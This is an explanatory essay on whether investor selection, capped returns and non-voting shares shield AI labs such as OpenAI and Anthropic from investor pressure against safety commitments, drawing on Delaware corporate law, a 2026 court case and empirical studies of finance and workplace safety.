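# Investor selection, capped returns and non-voting shares as protection for an AI lab's safety commitments

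## How do investors influence a company, and what are these tools meant to stop?

Building the most capable AI models costs billions of dollars, and most of that money comes from investors who expect a profit. Some AI labs, the companies that build these models, have also made safety commitments, which are promises to delay, limit or forgo something profitable if a safety condition is not met. The best-known examples are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. These labs have three main financial tools for keeping investors from undoing their commitments. They can take money only from investors who share their mission, cap what investors earn, or sell them shares that carry no vote. In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, Weiss (2026) uses the term Aligned Structuring for a wider family of designs, including capped returns, that divide control and cash in a startup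 so that the public interest comes before profit.

Suppose a lab's safety staff find a dangerous flaw in a new model shortly before its launch and ask for six months to fix it. The lab expects the model to earn $500 million a month in profit. If customers go elsewhere in the meantime and the lab never recovers that profit, the delay costs it $3 billion.

### Who can overturn the delay

Safety staff can usually only make recommendations. The chief executive decides, but the board of directors, the small group with legal authority over the company, can overrule or replace the chief executive. In an ordinary company, the stockholders elect the directors.

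A share normally combines two kinds of rights. Cash-flow rights entitle the holder to part of the company's profits and sale value. Control rights let the holder vote, appoint directors, or approve or block decisions. An investor with 5% of the cash-flow rights stands to lose about $150 million from the delay, so it has a reason to object. Control rights are one way to act on that objection. A company can separate the two kinds of rights by issuing classes of shares with different terms. If the classes carry unequal votes, the company has a dual-class structure.

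Directors owe the company and its stockholders a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act with care and loyalty. Anthropic is incorporated in the US state of Delaware, where directors of an ordinary company must aim at long-term value for stockholders and may consider other people's interests only as a means to that end. They could still approve the six-month delay by arguing that a disaster would cost stockholders more than $3 billion. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit, a stated public benefit and the interests of those the company affects. Its directors could approve the delay even if they expected it to leave stockholders poorer.

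### The levers that financiers hold

Voting is investors' most obvious tool, but it is often slow. Stockholders who dislike the delay can elect other directors at the next meeting, by which time the six months may be over. A board seat works faster. Venture capital funds, which back many young companies in the hope that one or two will pay for the rest, often take board seats and stay close to management. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, points out that this way of investing also gives them a reason to encourage risky strategies.

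A consent right lets an investor block decisions listed in a contract, even if its shares carry no votes. The investor can't use this right to order the model's release. But if the lab goes six months without the expected revenue, it may have to borrow or issue new shares, and an investor whose consent it needs for that can ask for an earlier launch in exchange. Labs that many investors want to fund can negotiate weaker consent rights. Goodwin's *When Everyone Wants In* (2026), a law firm's note on AI financings, gives the example of a veto over the sale of the company that applies only if the sale would return less than a set multiple of the money invested.

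Staged financing means that investors pay in instalments and can withhold the next one. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) cites Weiss's point that venture funds may use this leverage to push a lab to give safety less weight. How hard they can push depends on how much cash the lab has. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's stock-market filing, put Anthropic's cash at $131 billion. The share offering that closed in November came to about $94 billion more, nearly all of it new money for the company (Anthropic, 2026). A lab with that much cash can survive a six-month delay. But Mowshowitz also counts roughly $800 billion in commitments to pay for computing power and expects the company to need more, so investors still have some leverage, though less than before.

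*Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (Cook, 2026), a Delaware case from July 2026, shows investors using several levers together at MPower Financing, a small PBC that lends to international students. The judge took the facts from the complaint, as courts do when deciding whether to dismiss a case. MPower's loan terms required it to hold $17 million in cash by January 31, 2025, and it was going to miss the deadline. Two funds that owned about a quarter of its stock and nearly $109 million of its debt offered $15 million on January 20. On January 30, a day before the deadline, they raised the offer to $20 million and added a right to convert their debt into stock at $2.04 a share, compared with the $15.50 investors had paid in 2021. Converting the debt would give the funds nearly 85% of the company.

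Holders of more than half the stock wrote to the board to object and ask for a stockholder vote, but they never got one. A committee of independent directors looked for better offers, then approved the deal at a slightly higher conversion price. The funds gained the right to appoint seven directors, and MPower needed their written consent to issue stock, borrow, merge, or hire and fire managers. Nobody in the case accused the funds of wanting to abandon MPower's mission, so it isn't an example of a broken promise, but it shows that a company's need for cash by a deadline can outweigh a majority of the votes.

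Investors can also sell their shares or decline to put in more money. At a listed company, heavy selling lowers the share price, which makes raising money by issuing shares more expensive and can attract a takeover bid. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales explained how the threat of a takeover erodes a company's promises, and *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* takes its title from their name for the process. A bidder offers stockholders a good price, planning to recover the money by dropping a costly promise. Small stockholders accept because they know that no single sale will decide the outcome, even if they would prefer the company to keep its promise. Managers who expect such a bid drop the promise themselves to prevent it. The argument has less force where founders hold most of the votes, because a bidder can't buy control without them. Even without a takeover threat,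 the share price could be lower. Before the listing, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that PBC status could lead some investors to discount the stock.

Some investors are also suppliers. The US competition regulator, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic, which by early 2025 involved more than $20 billion of investment. All three investors sell computing power and build their own AI models. According to a digest of the findings, Squire Patton Boggs' *FTC Report on AI Sector Illuminates Future Enforcement*, they received equity in the labs, a share of their revenue, and what the FTC called "consultation, control, and exclusivity rights", and the labs had to spend large sums on the investors' cloud services. Such a supplier loses sales as well as profits when a lab postpones a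 model. It also has more leverage over the lab. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, once told an interviewer that losing Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyze the company's work.

Finally, investors can influence a company through its staff. An employee who owns 0.01% of the hypothetical lab loses $300,000 from the delay. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls employees and suppliers "superstakeholders" if they have large stakes in future profit and the company cannot do without them. Financiers have influence over this group because they buy its members' shares. A 2024 sale of employee shares to the investment firm Thrive Capital valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, outside investors began to pull out of a planned purchase of staff shares, employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and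 Altman was back within days. *Amoral Drift* acknowledges that it can only speculate about motives here, and loyalty to Altman would explain the employees' threats about as well as money does.

### Suing the directors of a PBC

Lawsuits are the remaining way to influence the company, and PBC law makes them a weak one. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* chapter gives directors no duty to outsiders on account of the public benefit, so if the lab cancels the six-month delay and the model hurts someone, that person cannot sue the directors for failing to balance interests. Only stockholders can, and only if together they own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, either 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

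Listing greatly lowers this threshold. Anthropic's May 2026 funding round valued it at $965 billion, so 2% was worth about $19 billion. Anthropic (2026) priced its November offering at $83 a share, so $2 million buys about 24,100 shares at that price. Many funds and some individuals can now meet the condition. The threshold refers to outstanding shares and makes no exception for non-voting shares.

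Winning such a lawsuit is harder than getting it into court. The statute treats directors as having met their duties if their decision was informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest, unless it would at an ordinary company. In the MPower case, Cook added that being chosen by an investor does not by itself create a conflict either. So a director who owns shares and was chosen by a venture fund could vote to release the unsafe model and still count as disinterested.

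Cook dismissed the MPower suit under these rules because the complaint addressed only one of the three interests that PBC directors must balance. The stockholders had complained that the committee did not search hard enough for a better price. Cook read the last condition as a bar on waste, meaning a deal in which the company gets literally nothing in return. Even if stockholders prove a failure to balance, the directors may owe no damages. Unless the company's charter provides otherwise, the statute does not count such a failure as bad faith or disloyalty under the rules that let a company shield its directors from damages, as long as the directors had no conflict of interest.

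PBCs have existed in Delaware since 2013, and this was the first ruling on their directors' duties. Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues conclude in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that an informed and disinterested board with a rational purpose should have significant protection. They are right, but the board has that protection whether it grants or refuses the safety staff's request. Investors would very probably lose a suit against a board that grants the six months, and so would stockholders who care about safety if they sued a board that refuses. PBC status therefore lets a lab keep its safety commitments but gives nobody much power to enforce them.

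The ruling did weaken one other source of investor influence. Once the board of an ordinary corporation has decided to sell control, it must seek the best price for stockholders. Cook held that directors of a public benefit corporation have no such duty, so they are free to reject a high bidder who would scrap the company's safety work.

### What each tool touches

Investor selection means taking money only from investors who share the lab's mission. Some are impact investors, who seek a social or environmental result as well as a financial return. A capped return limits an investor's total payout, usually to a multiple of the amount invested, and any excess goes elsewhere. OpenAI's cap was as high as 100 times the investment, which would limit the return on $10 million to $1 billion. A non-voting share, such as Anthropic's Class N stock, has cash-flow rights but no vote on general matters.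 According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Class N differs from the ordinary Class A only in voting and conversion, and its holders are mainly strategic business partners.

In the table, "motive" means that investors keep the lever but have less reason to pull it.

| Lever | How it could end the six-month delay | Investor selection | Capped return | Non-voting shares |
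|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | Elect directors who favor release | Motive | Motive | Removes it |
| Board seats | Argue and vote for release from inside | Motive | Motive | Removes elected seats, but not contractual ones |
| Consent rights | Block the fundraising that a delay makes necessary | Motive | Motive | No effect |
| Staged financing | Withhold the next instalment | Motive | Motive | No effect |
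| Selling or not reinvesting | Lower the share price, attract a bidder | Motive, until the shares change hands | Motive | Stops a bidder from gaining control through these shares; the price can still fall |
| Supply contracts | Restrict computing power or raise its price | Motive, if the supplier is one of the chosen investors | No effect on the supplier's sales | No effect |
| Lawsuits | Claim that directors neglected stockholders | Motive | Motive | No effect |
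| Staff equity | Employees press for release to protect their shares | No effect | Motive, if the cap covers staff | No effect |

The entries on motive for capped returns apply only when an investor's returns are close to the cap. An investor whose returns are far below it loses from the delay just as an uncapped investor would.

These tools can also strengthen the forms of investor influence that they don't remove. If a lab turns investors away or offers them less favorable terms, fewer will be willing to fund it, and it will depend more on each remaining investor when the next instalment of funding is due. OpenAI said it changed its structure because donations and capped profits were inadequate.

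### The test of insulation

Weiss allows that these structures may be better understood as PR than as ways of enforcing safety. Which they are can't be determined from a company's charter alone. It also depends on whether a safety decision would have been different if financiers had wanted it to be. The less their wishes would have changed the decision, the more insulated it was.

Few events test whether the structure works. If the investors favored the six-month delay or did not care about it, its survival is no evidence that the structure works. If the company reverses the delay after investors complain, that is evidence against the structure, unless the safety staff had already fixed the flaw. Delays that nobody proposes, because everyone expects the investors to refuse, are the hardest to detect. They leave no record, so a count of open conflicts will understate the investors' influence.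 A structure that works when a delay costs $30 million may also fail when one costs $3 billion.

A decision protected from investor pressure can still be a bad one. Fried and Reiter use "mission guardian" for a director or trustee whom investors do not choose and who may put the mission ahead of investors' returns. The usual worry is that guardians will do too little to resist financial pressure. Fried and Reiter think they may also do too much, and harm both the investors and the mission.

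Founders who hold most of the votes can ignore an investor's objections to a delay, but they can also cancel the delay themselves. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic's founders to run the company indefinitely through a special share, and reads the filing as letting founders and employees together overrule the trust that elects most of the company's directors. That would give strong protection against outside stockholders but very little against insiders, many of whom own stock and may want what the investors want.

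No class of share reduces the pressure from rivals. Mowshowitz takes Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will not slow down on its own while others carry on, and Fried and Reiter expect firms without guardians to take whatever business a guarded firm gives up. Governments can push for either caution or speed. Delaware and California oversee OpenAI because it began as a nonprofit, which gives officials there a way to hold it to its mission, while a government that wanted the new model for its own use might press for early release. These pressures often coincide with pressure from investors, so the test has to be applied carefully. If a competitor's launch would have ended the six-month delay even at a lab with no investors, the end of the delay isn't evidence that the financial tools failed.

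## Does pressure from financiers make companies less safe?

Insulating a lab's decisions from investors and lenders is useful only if they affect safety. AI labs are too few and too young to provide statistics on this, so the evidence comes from factories, mines, airlines, hospitals and oil wells. Most studies of these industries link financial pressure to more injuries or deaths, with typical increases of 5% to 15%. However, a large study of company buyouts found that injuries fell by about the same percentage after a buyout. Any account of how finance affects safety has to explain both results.

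### Earnings forecasts

Stock analysts forecast the earnings of listed companies, and investors punish companies that fall short. A company that only just meets its forecast has often cut spending or pushed up output to get there. Caskey and Ozel's *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (2017) treated such US companies as under strain and compared their injury records with those of companies that missed the forecast or beat it comfortably. The sample covered 868 firms and 35,350 yearly records from individual workplaces, according to the pair's article *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (MEC&F Expert Engineers, 2017).

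OHS Insider's *New Study Finds Efforts to Meet Financial Benchmarks May Undermine Safety* reports that about one worker in 24 was injured at firms that just met earnings forecasts, compared with one in 27 at other firms, a difference of roughly 12%. The extra injuries were associated with heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending, which pays for training and supervision. The study's main weakness is that Caskey and Ozel could not observe the pressure itself. A surge in orders could help a company meet its forecast and also exhaust its workers, without anyone thinking about the share price.

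Outside scrutiny from analysts may protect workers, even though short-term targets endanger them. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports lower injury rates at firms that more analysts follow, especially where internal oversight is weak. Managers at these firms are also more likely to discuss safety on earnings calls.

### Debt and cash

Debt puts pressure on a company because it must pay interest even in a bad year. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched the finances of 2,251 US firms with 43,721 yearly injury records from 2002 to 2009. When a firm's debt rose by an amount equal to 22% of its assets (one standard deviation across firms), its workplaces had 5.6% more injuries the following year. Injuries serious enough to cause a missed day of work rose by 6.5%. Cohn and Wardlaw compared the same workplaces over time, so the result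 can't simply reflect heavier borrowing in dangerous industries.

Bad management could still cause both debt and accidents, and Cohn and Wardlaw warn against treating the debt result as strong evidence of cause. They therefore looked at three events that changed companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety:

- A 2004 tax break let US firms bring home foreign profits cheaply.
- The credit freeze of 2007 and 2008 squeezed firms whose loans happened to fall due.
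- Swings in the oil price changed how much cash oil producers had for their other businesses.

Together the tests imply that a one-standard-deviation rise in cash flow cuts injuries by 8% to 12%. The oil test covers only 19 oil producers, but any other explanation would have to fit all three events.

Safety spending pays off slowly and serious accidents are rare, so its benefits are hard to show to investors and it is easy to cut. Cohn and Wardlaw also found that firms with more injuries were worth less, which suggests that some of these cuts hurt stockholders too. They cite the 2005 explosion that killed 15 workers at BP's Texas City refinery. Investigators partly blamed a decision, made under pressure to cut costs, not to replace a worn valve.

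Lenders can apply this pressure without owning shares. Loan agreements contain conditions called covenants, such as the requirement that MPower hold $17 million in cash. If a borrower breaks one, its lender gains a say in how the company is run. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) links lenders' intervention after such breaches to worse safety for rank-and-file workers, and attributes this to the cost cuts that lenders impose. Companies that break covenants are often already short of cash, so it is hard to separate the lender's influence from the effects of the shortage. Still, this is the closest evidence on financiers whose power comes from contracts rather than votes.

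Pressure can also come from a boom. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* follows US metal mines as world prices change. When prices rise, a mine has more money for safety but also loses more revenue for every hour it stops work. Injuries and breaches of safety rules rose substantially with prices. They fell only when a mine received more cash without a higher price for its output. So having plenty of money doesn't make a company safer if the boom that supplies it also makes delay expensive.

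### Recalls and air accidents

Financial trouble can also endanger customers. Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017), in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, found that firms with more debt, or closer to failing, were more likely to recall a product, and that their recalls were more frequent and more severe. To test whether financial trouble caused the recalls, they used two shocks that cut cash flow across whole industries and compared firms by how much debt came due when the financial crisis began. Recalls are an imperfect count of unsafe products, because a recall happens only if someone finds the defect and acts on it.

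Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, measured airline safety by accidents, which are hard to hide. The study covered 35 US airlines from 1957 to 1986 and tested whether profits in one year predicted accidents in the next. An operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents, which at the accident rates of the early 1980s would mean a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. The estimate is imprecise and just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The effect was larger and clearer when Rose compared each airline only with its own record, which counts against the idea that some airlines are both more profitable and safer because they have better managers.

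The link was strongest at smaller airlines. Rose found no clear effect on accidents at the largest airlines, and suggests that regulators may watch those airlines more closely or that large airlines may find it easier to raise money. Labs like OpenAI and Anthropic are also large and can raise money easily, but they have no equivalent of the aviation regulator's long-established inspections.

### When financiers take control

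Private equity funds buy whole companies, so they hold both the cash-flow rights and the control rights. They usually borrow much of the purchase price and try to sell at a profit within several years. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) examined 1,674 US nursing homes that such funds bought in 128 deals. It used the records of 4.2 million short-stay patients on Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for older Americans, and counted deaths during the stay and the 90 days after it.

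A before-and-after comparison with other homes shows deaths rising by about 2% after a buyout. But the homes also admitted healthier patients after a buyout, so this comparison understates the effect. Gupta and colleagues corrected for this by using distance, since patients tend to choose a nearby home. Whether the nearest home belongs to a private equity fund has little to do with how ill a patient is, so distance works as a partial substitute for random assignment. They found that going to a private-equity home raised the chance of death by 11%. An early draft, *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients?*, estimated 10%, or 20,150 lives lost over twelve years.

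After the buyouts, nursing assistants, who do most of the daily care, worked 3% fewer hours per patient. Interest payments more than tripled, and quality fell mainly in homes with larger financial liabilities. Some patients did slightly better after a buyout. The main weakness of this evidence is that the funds chose which homes to buy, and the results may not hold for other homes.

Newer research on healthcare has mixed results. In September 2025, Sneha Kannan and colleagues compared 49 hospitals that private equity bought with 293 similar ones. After the purchases, deaths in emergency departments rose by 7 per 10,000 visits, or 13%, and those departments cut salary spending by 18%, according to Miller, in *Deaths Rose in Emergency Rooms After Hospitals Were Acquired by Private Equity*. Intensive care units also cut staff, but deaths there did not change significantly compared with other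 hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Staffing cuts, ED mortality increases follow private equity hospital acquisition, study finds*. *Private Equity Acquisition in Primary Care and Avoidable Hospitalizations*, from 2026, examined doctors' practices and found no significant change in preventable hospital admissions and 1.4% fewer emergency visits.

One of the largest studies outside healthcare contradicts the idea that profit-seeking owners make companies more dangerous. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) tracked 13,452 workplaces of 244 listed US companies that private equity funds bought and took off the stock market between 1997 and 2007. Yearly injuries per employee fell by 11% to 15% compared with similar workplaces in the same industries, and the fall appeared in the second year and lasted at least until the fourth. Two of the three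 economists had written or co-written the work on debt, and they had expected the opposite. Cohn told Buyouts that they were "a little surprised" (*Take-privates may make companies safer*).

Government inspectors who arrived unannounced also found fewer violations, which suggests that injuries didn't fall merely because the new owners discouraged workers from reporting them. Closing the most dangerous sites doesn't explain the decline either, since the job cuts were mostly at the safer ones. Executives told the researchers that the new owners collected more data, monitored operations more closely and concentrated on the core business, and some said that reducing injuries had been an explicit aim. The owners seem to have profited, since firms whose injuries fell further were more likely to return to the stock market, usually the most lucrative way for a fund to sell. As with the nursing homes,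 however, the funds chose their targets, and they may have picked companies that were easy to improve.

### What could reconcile the findings

One explanation is that owners who want profit will pay for safety if harm costs them money. Bellon (2022), *Does Private Equity Ownership Make Firms Cleaner?*, tested this using data on the toxic chemicals companies pumped into 166,279 US oil and gas wells. In states with stricter than average enforcement, private equity ownership reduced toxic chemical use by about 25%. Between 2016 and 2018, court rulings and a change of government removed the threat of new rules on federal and Native American land. Private equity firms then increased their use of toxic chemicals there by about 40% relative to their wells elsewhere.

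Bellon argues that this explains the conflict between the two buyout studies. An injured worker has a clear legal claim against the employer, while a nursing home's patients often can't judge their care and find it hard to sue. Homes also get about 75% of their revenue from the government, so they may lose little business over bad care. The forecast study fits this account. Caskey and Ozel report on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that meeting a forecast was less strongly linked to injuries in states where injuries raised a firm's insurance costs more, in industries with strong unions, and at firms that depended on government contracts they could lose over a poor safety record. Bellon tested the idea only on wells, though, and it fits some cases badly. Air crashes are highly visible and lead to lawsuits, yet Rose found more of them at less profitable airlines. One reason may be that an airline pays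 much less for an accident than society does, as Stamolampros points out in a later airline study.

A buyout may also free a listed company from quarterly forecasts, making it easier to spend on safety that pays off later. Cohn and colleagues found that injuries fell further after buyouts of companies with many analysts and investors who traded often. In a 2018 draft, they found no fall at companies that were already private. They call the link to short-term pressure speculative, because such companies may differ in other ways. Injuries fell less after buyouts that relied more on borrowing, which agrees with Cohn and Wardlaw's earlier result. A buyout can therefore reduce short-term pressure while adding pressure from debt, and its effect on safety depends on which is stronger.

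### What carries over to AI labs

Liability protects people less well when the possible harm exceeds the company's value. Take the lab whose six-month delay costs $3 billion. Suppose the lab is worth $1 trillion and releasing the model without the fix has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, so society should want the delay. But stockholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, so their expected loss is at most $1 billion. On money alone, they should prefer to release the model, even if the courts would reliably take everything the lab owns.

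The same investors may make a lab more careful about smaller, more visible failures. A lab quickly loses sales if its model leaks customers' data or gives business users wrong answers, so profit-seeking investors have a reason to prevent that. Financial pressure could therefore make a lab more reliable in everyday use while leading it to take greater risks with rare disasters, so a good record in everyday use is weak evidence that the lab is guarding against disasters.

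The mining study probably describes the leading labs better than the studies of cash shortages do. Anthropic has plenty of cash, but each month of delay is expensive when demand is high and rivals are close behind. Debt may matter more than one would expect from its cash, because the lab's commitments to pay for computing power, like debt, require revenue on a schedule. A stock market listing adds pressure to meet quarterly forecasts, and non-voting shares remove neither that pressure nor the pressure to make scheduled payments.

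Bellon did find one case in which investors without control had no effect. In some oil and gas deals, private equity funds pay for wells in return for a share of the income but get no power over management. Unlike full ownership, these deals did not reduce pollution in strict states. This supports the idea that cash-flow rights alone give investors little influence. But the test covered places where funds with control would have made wells cleaner, so it doesn't show that investors without control are equally unable to make a company less safe. The lenders who intervene after a broken covenant also have no votes, yet they seem to affect safety.

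The size of these effects can't be carried over to AI labs. A 12% rise in injuries comes from thousands of small choices about overtime, training and repairs, whereas a safety commitment may depend on a single decision by a board that knows what it promised. If the promise was public, the board could be harder to pressure. But labs also make small choices, such as how many people test a model and for how long, and pressure could make these choices less careful without anyone formally breaking a commitment.

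No one can expect similar statistics for AI disasters. The airlines in Rose's study averaged more than one accident a year each, and even with three decades of data the effect of profits on safety was hard to detect. Earlier researchers with smaller samples had found little or no link. A few labs could operate under strong financial pressure for years without a catastrophe, and researchers would learn almost nothing from that record about whether the pressure had made one more likely.

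## Can a lab choose its investors when it needs billions?

If financial pressure can make a lab less safe, the simplest defense is to take money only from investors who won't apply it. Small labs have managed this. Anthropic raised its first $124 million in 2021 from a group led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had long warned that advanced AI could endanger humanity. By October 2026 it had raised $141 billion, according to Mowshowitz, and its owners included Amazon, Google and funds owned by Gulf governments. A lab that keeps growing runs out of investors like Tallinn, because few people both worry about AI and have billions of dollars to invest.

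### Screening, warning, refusing and limiting resale

Before accepting money, a lab can screen potential investors by asking how soon they need it back, what else they own and how they would react to a costly delay. The answers are more reliable from people who invest their own fortunes, because they can decide to give up $150 million for the sake of safety. The manager of a venture fund invests other people's money, usually has to return it within about ten years, and owes those people a duty to seek a profit. Even a manager who shares the lab's mission may therefore have to object to a six-month delay.

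A lab can also warn investors and let unsuitable ones rule themselves out. *OpenAI LP* (OpenAI, 2019), which announced the lab's new for-profit company, said that all investors signed an agreement putting OpenAI's charter, a statement of its mission and principles, ahead of their financial stake. The paperwork opened with a notice of this in a large purple box. In a later version of the notice, OpenAI advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", because nobody could know what role money would play after the arrival of artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most kinds of work. It also warned that the company might never make a profit and had no obligation to pay one out. According to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*, the for-profit's operating agreement also included the advice about donations.

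Such a warning works only if the wrong investors believe it. Share prospectuses routinely warn buyers that they could lose everything, and people buy anyway. OpenAI also offered its first outside investors up to 100 times their money, though donors don't normally expect a return. Those investors included the charitable foundation of Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, and the venture firm Khosla Ventures, and OpenAI called them "mission-aligned". But when the board dismissed Altman in 2023, investors pressed for his return and considered writing their holdings down to zero, as Weiss recounts.

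heise's *Investments are donations* found the notice on OpenAI's website in 2024, at a time when Altman was reportedly telling staff that the company would change its structure. The notice may have been more useful in a possible lawsuit than as a filter, since an investor who had signed it would struggle to sue over a delay. OpenAI replaced the company it described with a public benefit corporation in October 2025, as it explains in OpenAI's *Our structure*.

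Refusing investors is stricter than warning them. In 2024 Anthropic ruled out Saudi investors on national security grounds. Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* contrasts that decision with the company's later search for money elsewhere in the Gulf. A refusal costs a lab little if another investor will pay the same price, but a great deal if nobody else has the money.

None of these filters lasts if investors can sell their shares to anyone. Private companies therefore often require investors to get the company's consent before selling, or keep the right to buy the shares first. Anthropic's shares carried transfer restrictions before its listing, according to SmartAsset. Investors pay less for shares they may not be able to sell, so the lab has to give up more shares to raise the same money.

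### How much founders can promise

Each filter shrinks the group of people who can fund the lab. In *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting*, Aghion and Bolton (1992) model a founder who has an idea but no money and needs funding from an investor with different goals. The investor cares only about financial returns, while the founder also cares about what economists call private benefits, such as the satisfaction of running the project in a particular way. No contract can foresee every decision, so the two must agree in advance on who will make the decisions it doesn't cover.

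In *Financial Contracting*, Hart (2001) gives the example of a founder who owns 10% of a project and gets satisfaction worth $100 from keeping it going. If stopping would save $200, the founder and investor would together be better off stopping, but a founder in charge would carry on because the founder's share of the saving is only $20. If stopping would save just $80, they would be better off carrying on, but an investor in charge would stop anyway. Aghion and Bolton's solution is to let the investor decide when money matters most and the founder decide when private benefits do, as long as the investor can expect to recover the original investment. A later comment with the same title as their paper, *An incomplete contracts approach to financial contracting*, showed that their main result on this kind of contract needs one more condition.

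The founder and investor could also bargain after the contract is signed, but the investor has the advantage. When stopping saves $200 and the founder is in charge, the investor can offer the founder between $80 and $180 to stop. When stopping saves $80 and the investor is in charge, the founder would have to offer the investor at least $72 to carry on, but has no money to do so. So a lab's investors can pay its founders to give up the right to delay products, but founders who have given it up can rarely afford to buy it back.

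Aghion and Bolton's model includes only the founder and the investor. Founders may get satisfaction from keeping a dangerous AI model off the market, but most of the benefit goes to the public, which doesn't take part in the negotiations. A deal that suits both founders and investors can therefore be bad for everyone else.

The investor's need to get the money back also limits how much founders can raise. Pledgeable income is the part of a project's value that founders can credibly promise to outsiders. Investors will not fund a project that needs more than this, even if its total value, including the founders' private benefits, exceeds its cost. Goldstein's lecture notes, *Financial Contracting*, explain that founders can raise more by giving the investor control when things go badly, because they can then promise a higher return.

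Suppose outside investors believe that a lab will be worth $100 billion once it has their money, as long as it always does what is most profitable. If the founders keep the right to delay unsafe products, investors expect less profit and value the lab at $70 billion. To raise $60 billion, the founders must sell 60% of the lab if they give up the right, or about 86% if they keep it. They can't raise $80 billion without giving up the right, because investors would pay only $70 billion for the whole lab if the founders kept it.

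| Sum raised | Share sold without the right to delay | Share sold with it | Founders' remaining stake without the right | Founders' remaining stake with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 10% | 14% | $90 billion | $60 billion |
| $60 billion | 60% | 86% | $40 billion | $10 billion |
| $80 billion | 80% | Impossible | $20 billion | Impossible |

The right costs the founders $30 billion whether they raise $10 billion or $60 billion, but this is a third of their wealth in the first case and three-quarters in the second. Founders who were happy to pay for a safety commitment when they needed little money may refuse when they need more, even if they care about safety just as much.

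Choosing its investors could raise the lab's valuation above $70 billion. Investors who want the lab to delay unsafe products might value it at $90 billion with the right in place. The founders could then raise $60 billion by selling 67%, or $80 billion by selling 89%. But if these investors have only $20 billion and the lab needs $60 billion, ordinary investors must supply the other $40 billion. Everyone in a funding round usually pays the same price, so the ordinary investors would set it, and the founders would again have to sell 86%.

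### Money in instalments

Staged financing gives investors more leverage as a startup uses up its cash. The startup can look for other investors, but, as Weiss explains, they will wonder why the fund that knows it best has refused to pay.

Weiss uses an example to show why even a perfectly public-spirited person in charge might give in to an investor. A startup with almost no cash could add a safety feature that would make its first product worth 10 points more to society but somewhat less profitable. Its investor threatens to withdraw all funding unless the startup releases the product immediately, without the feature. If the startup closes, society neither gains nor loses.

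| Product's value to society without the feature | Value with the feature | Decision if there is no threat | Decision under the threat | Cost of the threat to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -15 | -5 | Don't release | Don't release | 0 |
| -5 | 5 | Release with the feature | Close the startup | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | Release with the feature | Release without the feature | 10 |

The threat does the most harm in the last case, where the product is already good enough that releasing it is better than closing. Weiss concludes that managers who give in are not necessarily corrupt or insincere. Only someone determined to reduce risk whatever the consequences could ignore such threats completely, and would also deprive society of useful products.

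The example assumes that the investor would carry out the threat, which is doubtful. An investor who closed a company because its product would be somewhat less profitable would lose the whole investment to avoid losing a small part of it. A threat to pay less for shares in the next round is easier to believe.

Investors can also write conditions into the contract, and Anthropic's two largest outside shareholders have done so. Amazon invested $5 billion in April 2026 and agreed to add up to $20 billion tied to commercial milestones, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports from the company's filings that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. With such terms, neither company needs to threaten anything. If a six-month delay made Anthropic miss a revenue target, Google could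 withhold the money.

### Anthropic's investors from 2021 to 2026

InterCapital, an investment site, calls Anthropic's series of funding rounds one of the steepest in the history of private markets. The table shows the main steps before Anthropic's listing.

| Date | Funding | Amount | Company's valuation | Notable investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | Series A | $124 million | Not announced | Jaan Tallinn |
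| April 2022 | Series B | $580 million | Not announced | Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX |
| May 2023 | Series C | $450 million | Not announced | Spark Capital, Google, Salesforce, Zoom |
| 2023 and 2024 | Amazon's first investments | $8 billion | Varied | Amazon |
| September 2025 | Series F | $13 billion | $183 billion | ICONIQ, Qatar Investment Authority |
| February 2026 | Series G | $30 billion | $380 billion | Coatue, Singapore's GIC, Abu Dhabi's MGX |
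| April 2026 | First part of new cloud company investments | $15 billion | $350 billion for Google's part | Google, Amazon |
| May 2026 | Series H | $65 billion | $965 billion | Altimeter, Amazon, Baillie Gifford, Brookfield |

In its first two rounds, Anthropic came closest to selecting investors as a safety measure. Weiss notes that well-known advocates of taking extreme AI risks seriously, not traditional venture funds, led both rounds. The rounds were 11 and 25 times the size of the typical Series A ($11 million) and Series B ($23 million) at the time. Yet the $704 million they brought in was only about half a percent of what the company had raised by October 2026.

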